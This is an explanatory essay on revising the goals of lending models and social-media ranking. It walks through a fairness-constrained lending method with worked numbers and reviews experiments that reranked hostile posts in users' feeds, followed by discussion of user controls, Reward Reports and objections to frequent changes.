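ELF splits the past records in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate model and the other to estimate how people would have fared under that model, giving more weight to past decisions that the new model would make more often. Suppose the old model approved half the applicants with a certain kind of file. Those approved later saved 6% of their income and those refused saved 2%, for an average of 4%. If the new model would approve 80% of these applicants, each approved case gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each refused case gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The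 estimated average under the new model is then 5.2%.

ELF then accounts for chance. Suppose the old average in the disadvantaged group was 4%, the estimate for the new model is 4.3%, and the weighted results have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 400 people from the group in the test data, the lower 95% limit is about 3.9%, below the old average, so ELF returns "No Solution Found" and the lender keeps its old rule. With 1,600 people, the limit is about 4.1%, and the new model passes. This check is useful because it prevents a lender from changing its rule on weak evidence.

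The method works only if the old model had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A lender with a fixed threshold never approved anyone below it, so weighting its records cannot show how those people would have done with a loan. The random test loans described earlier would help. The lender also has to find out how refused applicants fared, perhaps from credit-agency records. The guarantee holds only if conditions stay the same, which Weber and colleagues admit is awkward when the outcome takes years to measure.

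Later methods haven't removed these difficulties. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, methods that account for the effects of decisions must still either know how those decisions influence people or learn by experimenting on them. They also cite Jin and colleagues (2026), who designed training losses that make repeated retraining reduce unfairness.

Protecting a group's average can hide harm within the group. If 80 members gain 10 points each and 20 lose 30 points each, the average still rises by 2 points. Baumann identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off, so a lender should also check the results for subgroups.

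### Second looks and gradual thresholds

Some lenders will find it simpler to leave the model unchanged and have a loan officer, or another model with different data, review the applicants it only just refuses. Suppose the invented lender refuses 200 people whose average chance of repaying is 80%. Reviewers then find from bank statements that 100 of them have an 88% chance and the other 100 a 72% chance. Approving the first 100 earns 28 units, less the cost of the reviews.

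A loan officer reviewing a refusal needs new facts, because an officer who sees only the original file can add little except personal judgement, good or bad. The lender should record every reversal and track how those loans perform. These records also give the lender some repayment data on people it would otherwise have refused, though they are not a random sample.

A lender that lowers its threshold should do so in steps. If it goes straight from 83% to 77%, it may approve thousands of people before the first of them have had time to default. Three steps of two points would limit the damage, but the change would take three years if the lender waited a year after each step. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* describes a 2025 method called Performative Risk Control, which adjusts a threshold so that a chosen measure of risk stays under control throughout retraining. The lender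 still has to choose the measure, and controlling its own losses would not necessarily protect borrowers.

US lenders can't lower the approval threshold for one race or sex only, even to undo a gap that their own model caused. Many rules in the fairness literature, including those of Valdrighi and colleagues, set a separate threshold for each group, so US lenders can't lawfully use them as they stand. Lenders can offer a second look to everyone within a few points of the threshold, but not only to Black applicants. For-profit lenders could also reach these applicants through special purpose credit programs until the 2026 rules barred those lenders from using race or sex to decide who is eligible.

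A lower threshold for everyone is lawful but more expensive. If one in six applicants between 80% and 83% belongs to the group the lender wants to reach, the lender makes six loans below its break-even point for each one that goes to that group. ELF avoids separate thresholds because its model does not take race or sex as an input. However, the lender uses group outcomes to choose the model, as in a search for a less discriminatory alternative, so the same legal doubts apply.

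### Ranking hostile posts lower

Platforms can change what they reward more freely than lenders can, and since 2024 researchers have tested several alternatives on real feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, one experiment moved the flagged posts far down the feeds of a random group. A parallel experiment added more such posts, and each experiment had its own comparison group.

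People in the first experiment saw 91% fewer flagged posts than their comparison group. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), their feelings towards the other party ended up 2.1 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.1). In the second experiment, feelings became 2.5 points colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the US trend, but that trend is slow. The lower end of the first interval is close to zero, but a chance result is less likely because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions. Nobody has shown how long the change lasts. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

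The evidence on lost engagement is less clear. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), found no significant change in time on X, likes or reshares. *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, The Decoder's article on the published version, reports that people with the cleaner feed spent less time on the platform and liked fewer posts. Some loss therefore seems likely, but the experiment was too small to measure it precisely.

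Hiding posts altogether may reduce engagement more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán, McCrosky and Stalinski (2025) hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users posted less toxic content, but they also saw fewer advertisements and spent less time on the platforms. Daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). The platforms' algorithms kept offering these users as much toxic content as before, so there was no sign that ordinary retraining would have fixed this.

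A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious, and that content can engage people without being good for them. The 9% loss therefore doesn't mean that users valued the toxic posts.

### Ranking for approval across divides

A platform can also reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, which researchers call bridging. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like post A, while 30% of each party like post B. If the parties are equal in size, A gets more likes overall, 35% against 30%. But if the platform ranks each post by its approval in the party that likes it less, B ranks first, with 30% against 10%. X and Polis, an online discussion tool, have used bridging algorithms with varying success, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024).

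In the largest test so far, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. Participants had either their normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down the feed. Another added news from credible sources. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts that a language model predicted average Republicans and Democrats would value, and the other with posts that challenged political stereotypes.

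Together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Only two rankings had a significant effect on polarization by themselves, one that added news and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting outrage. The cross-party ranking did not, but it relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, so it was a poor test of ranking by real cross-party approval.

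Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. The increase on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best, even for engagement. However, participants rated their experience of social media slightly worse, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

The polarization result was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes, so it could lose significance after a correction for multiple tests. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that small effects are still worth having because an algorithm can stay in place, whereas the larger effects of one-off exercises wear off.

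A test on Bluesky, a smaller social network, supports the idea that a calmer feed need not deter users. Bluesky's open design let researchers build whole feeds instead of reordering posts the platform had already chosen. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a test in which 2,000 US users got an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the 2024 election and nearly 80% after it.

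People with the feed that limited extreme posters saw less toxic content than those with the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. The rankings did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, and the site probably attracts people already tired of other feeds, so the results may not hold on Facebook.

### Surveys and user controls

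A platform that ranks by survey answers asks a small sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time. It then trains a model to predict the answer for every other post and gives that prediction a weight in the ranking score. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* notes that YouTube has long used viewer surveys in this way.

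The best outside evidence comes from Milli and colleagues, who built a feed based on users' stated preferences. Its posts expressed less anger than those in Twitter's feed, but fewer of them came from users' political opponents. A platform could therefore combine survey answers with a bridging term. Since only some people answer surveys, it should also check whether their answers predict what other users want, for example by paying a random sample to respond.

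Giving users detailed control over their feeds is technically possible. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But most people leave settings alone. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample of X users, only about a quarter were using the chronological feed. A control can also fail without users noticing, as the European Commission says TikTok's "not interested" button does.

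Users' controls over their feeds are most useful if they work, last, and apply from the start. A platform could ask every new user to choose a ranking instead of hiding the choice in a menu. It can measure success by whether people who ask for fewer dieting videos still get fewer a month later, rather than by how many people use the control. But a user's controls can't help much with harms that other people's feeds cause.

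Users can also act together to change a system. Baumann proposes strategies for music listeners to coordinate what they do on a streaming service so that its recommender gives emerging artists a fairer share of recommendations. These strategies don't require the company's help, but a record label could also use them to promote its own artists.

### Keeping a record of changes

After a few years of changes, staff may no longer know why a weight is 15 or what happened when it was 30. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies keep a document, called a Reward Report, and update it for as long as a system is in use. The report states what the system optimizes and why, who can change the system, which side effects the designers expect and how they will look for them. After each review, staff add what they observed and what they changed.

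For the invented lender, one entry might record that it lowered the threshold to 80% to test whether the model was too cautious. The entry would also record that only 77% of the 400 extra borrowers repaid, which was below the lender's limit of 78%, so it restored the old threshold. A later analyst could see that the lender had already tried the idea, and on how many loans. An auditor could check whether the lender had followed its own rollback rule.

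The published examples cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing program, the film site MovieLens and a traffic-control project. Researchers wrote them to demonstrate the format, so they don't show that a lender or large platform has used it to manage a live system. Some companies keep partial equivalents. Facebook published a dated log of its changes to political content, and Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts requires the lender to keep the inputs, prediction and decision for every application. Neither record fulfils the format's purpose of linking each change to a stated goal and an observed effect.

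An honest record, like an audit, could help a plaintiff, so companies may not keep one voluntarily. A regulator could require the record, or count a good one in the company's favour.

### Objections to frequent changes

If a lender keeps changing its rule, people can't plan around it. Someone who is refused and told to pay down a credit card might spend a year doing so and then find that the threshold has moved. The lender could solve this by honouring its old terms for a fixed period. Publishers have a similar complaint about changes to feeds. Frequent changes also make it harder to learn what each one did, because the effects of two changes in the same month may be impossible to separate. Scheduling changes, with exceptions for emergencies, would deal with most of these problems, but predictability is a poor reason to keep a rule that does serious harm.

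Commercial incentives are harder to overcome. The experiments suggest that a less hostile feed can reduce the time users spend on a platform by between zero and about a tenth, depending on the platform and the method. A company may accept a 1% drop in time spent to avoid bad publicity or a fine, but it is unlikely to accept a 9% drop while its competitors make no change. This is a reason to favour rules that apply to all large platforms.

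The most difficult objection is that nobody elected Meta, or a team of researchers, to decide how Americans should feel about their political opponents. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people became warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, and a committed party member could reasonably see the second effect as a loss. The list of attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues used includes "biased evaluation of politicized facts", which requires judging whose evaluation is biased. The researchers moved posts but removed none, and a co-author told Northeastern University that this was because of concerns about censorship.

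Engagement ranking also affects political feelings, and nobody elected the people who set its weights, so keeping the existing ranking is not a neutral choice. How much authority a company needs to change the ranking depends on its goal. It needs very little authority to stop sending teenagers hundreds of videos about self-harm. If it wants to change how voters see each other, it should at least publish that goal, test the effects and let users opt out.
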